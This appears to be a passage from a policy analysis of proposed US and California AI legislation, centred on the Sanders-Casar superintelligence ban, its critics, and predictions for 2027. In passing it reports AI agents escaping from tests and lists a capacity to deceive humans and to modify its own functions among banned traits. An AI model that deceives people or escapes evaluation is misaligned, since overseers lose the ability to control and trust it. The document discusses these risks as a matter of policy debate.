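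Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The government would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

The precursor traits would have the quickest effect. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, including inside a company. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes another, the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

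Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw models already in use, and it has a good case. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. A court might debate whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers automation, with no such qualifier. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but companies could still tell their customers, with some justification, that the products they use would disappear.

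The sponsors answer that companies had promised to stop on their own. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to halt or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, but that none has taken meaningful steps to do so. Using the companies' safety frameworks against them is effective, though it supports an enforceable pause better than a permanent ban.

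Some AI company employees endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself.

Opponents of the Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence include people who want strict regulation. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had defended SB 1047, supported a new AI agency and was open to a temporary pause, but called a permanent ban by one country too broad. He also thought the bill was naive about how hard it is to measure whether AI exceeds human ability, and said it neglected present harms. He preferred to let companies build more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority that they could control them. The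 Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

ITIF, the think tank whose president, Daniel Castro, defended DNS filtering in 2011, rejected the bill outright (ITIF 2026). Castro argued that AI's benefits were already tangible while many of the worst risks remained speculative, and that China would not stop just because the United States did. The first argument has weakened since AI agents began escaping from tests. The second is stronger because the American ban would take effect without waiting for a treaty. But it is less persuasive to the bill's supporters, who think a superintelligence nobody can control would be a disaster for whichever country built it.

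In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, and he thought some Republicans might support that bill. To revive the full bill, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### What each explanation predicts for 2027

The explanations differ most usefully in what they predict for proposals that no government has yet tried. Democrats will control Congress, but their bills will still face the filibuster and President Trump's veto. In California, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra's party controls the legislature.

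| Proposal | Money | Existing law | Low attention | Expert agreement | Last official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | Pass if the largest developers accept the cost | Stall in Congress; could pass in California | Pass, then weaken as officials write the details | No prediction while experts are divided | Becerra signs |
| Licensing before release | Passes only in a form that large companies can afford | Stalls in Congress | Companies struggle to stop it while voters are watching | No prediction | Trump vetoes a strict version |
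| Duties on open-weight models | Weakened or dropped | Stall in Congress | Weakened, since few voters follow the subject | Dropped if academics unite against them | No prediction |
| Limits on AI that improves AI | Fail unless they bind every major rival | Stall in Congress; could pass in California | Pass while the 2026 incidents are fresh | No prediction | Trump vetoes; Becerra has not committed himself |
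| Sanders-Casar ban | Fails | Fails | Gains more votes than the companies expect | No prediction | Trump vetoes |

Licensing shows why money doesn't always predict opposition. A Senate bill, S. 2938, as copied on Congress.wiki, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without taking part in a federal evaluation program, with fines of at least $1 million a day. A large developer can pay for the evaluation, and may gain if smaller rivals can't. Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market group, complained that established developers might manage under the licensing rules in Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft but startups would fare worse. By Olson's logic, a few large companies might support a license that investors in startups would fight.

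Duties on open-weight models would mainly burden a few developers and the researchers who use their models, while companies that sell access to closed models would have little to lose. The open-model developers and researchers organized effectively in 2024, and few voters know what model weights are. The explanations based on money and on low public attention therefore both predict that legislators will cut these duties first.

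The companies' statements complicate the prediction for limits on self-improvement. In September, several of their leaders endorsed a slowdown, which makes sense if each company would slow down as long as its rivals had to as well. But California's proposed cap would leave developers outside the state's practical reach free to continue.

The predictions about Trump rest on what he has said so far. At the United Nations in September, he attacked what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described AI development as a race the United States had to win. But he has changed his position on AI before, and he might accept a modest licensing rule in exchange for preempting state laws.

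Any single result in 2027 should change these estimates only moderately, as one veto does. Some results would count more than others:

- **Against money:** California enacts outside evaluators or a cap on self-improvement over the joint opposition of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and keeps the parts they objected to.
- **Against existing law:** Congress passes two or more of the proposals in the table. One would not be surprising, since policy changed within two years on about three in ten of Baumgartner's issues.
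- **Against low attention:** companies persuade legislators to drop a shutdown rule that polls show most voters know about and support, or they lose a dispute over obscure regulations at New York's new AI office.
- **Against expert agreement:** the EU requires companies to scan encrypted messages, despite the scientists' objections. This would also count against existing law.
- **Against the last official:** Becerra vetoes a bill containing the standards and independent verification he promised, or Trump signs a ban on self-improving AI without having changed his public position first.
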